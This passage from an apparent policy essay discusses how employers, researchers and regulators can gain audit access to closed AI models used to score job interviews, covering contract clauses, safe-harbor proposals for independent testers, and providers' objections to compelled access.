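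Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from formal standards, but the criticism seems fair. Even Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the tool. When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

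An employer could still benefit if an auditor under the accord had access to the weights and the provider agreed to add a fairness test. However, the accord does not require the provider to agree to the test or to show customers the result.

### Clauses a customer could negotiate

Without a law to rely on, an employer has to get access through its contract. These clauses would deal with most of the obstacles it faces:

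| Clause | Use in the interview case | Likely objection from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version, available for three years | Rerun the model that scored an applicant who complains | Cost of keeping old models running |
| 60 days' notice of changes, with both versions available | Send the same 200 pairs to each and compare the gaps | Slower updates and security fixes |
| Log-probabilities for the five possible scores | Measure small shifts with fewer requests | Risk of revealing how the model works |
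| Results of the provider's own fairness tests | Learn of known faults before using the model | Trade secrets and legal liability |
| A record of the model version behind each score | Check that an audit covered the right model | Cost, and exposure of internal systems |
| The right to send in an agreed auditor | Test the cause of a gap using activations | Security, staff time and precedent |

The objection to log-probabilities may be the easiest to meet, because the employer needs only five numbers and the provider could round them.

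To draft such clauses, it helps to use Schnurr's distinction between information that a supplier should volunteer and information that a customer should request. The contract should require the provider to announce updates in advance, since only the provider knows they are coming. The provider won't know that the employer is worried about hesitant applicants unless told, so the employer also needs a contact who will answer questions about them. For the most sensitive material, a trusted third party could check the provider's evidence and tell the employer only what it found.

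Public bodies have more experience than most employers with requiring access by contract. Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithmic systems that require suppliers to be open about how a system works and to cooperate with audits. A group of European public buyers later based model clauses on AI on these terms. Such clauses bind the company that sells the finished system. If that company rents a closed model, it cannot give the buyer access it does not have, so the buyer would need it to obtain matching terms from the model's provider. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms under Article 25, so that builders would not each have to start from the provider's own draft.

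A single employer that spends a few thousand dollars a year is unlikely to get the last clause in the table, though a large cloud company, a government or a group of employers might. Everyone else can more realistically ask for notice of changes and a fixed version of the model, both of which would improve the tests that employers can already run.

### Researchers and terms of service

Outside researchers often have no contract with the provider except the terms that every user accepts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for independent testing. Companies' terms prohibited some kinds of safety research, and researchers who broke them risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Several of the leading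 companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

The review proposes a *safe harbor*, a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Security researchers already have similar protection for work on ordinary software, through company policies and guidance from the US Justice Department. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection for AI research.

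A safe harbor would matter most for fairness tests that might break a provider's rules. Sending 1,000 résumés under different names looks like ordinary use. A tester who tries to make a model reveal its reasoning, or who opens several accounts to check whether a provider answers known auditors differently, is more likely to break the rules. A safe harbor would protect such testers from punishment but would not give them any new technical access. The provider could still withhold the reasoning, the log-probabilities and the activations.

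### The case against compelled access

Providers have reasonable objections to a general duty to open their models. Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could receive many broad or speculative requests, which would be costly and delay legitimate ones. Disclosure could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. If the duties are too heavy or too vague, providers may keep their models out of fields such as hiring and medicine, and people would then avoid the risks but also lose the benefits. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or commented on Schnurr's project, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views.

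Much of the burden comes from answering the same question many times. A provider could test its model once on hedged and plain answers and publish the result for every customer. Activations need more protection, such as the safeguards in the Commission's rules. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures, and a provider can object to an expert who lacks independence. The Commission can request only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. In the US, NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) similarly recommends that government help eligible evaluators get access, with safeguards for intellectual property, privacy and security.

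The threat to withdraw is harder to answer. If providers withdrew, some employers would lose a cheap and possibly fairer alternative to human interviewers, and might turn to a weaker model that nobody has tested. But if providers need not grant access, employers remain answerable for a tool whose faults they can measure but not explain. Forbidding a use in the terms of service would also do little for applicants if the provider knew that employers were ignoring the ban, so Schnurr would not let a provider escape its duties that way.

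Activations seldom prove that a model is fair, so giving every customer a right to them would also impose a large burden for little assurance. A law could instead grant access only after paired tests have found a gap. An employer or a group of applicants would submit the tests to a regulator, and the provider could then explain the gap. If the explanation was inadequate, the regulator could send in an expert. The Commission already has most of the powers it would need, but no clear instruction to use them to investigate discrimination.
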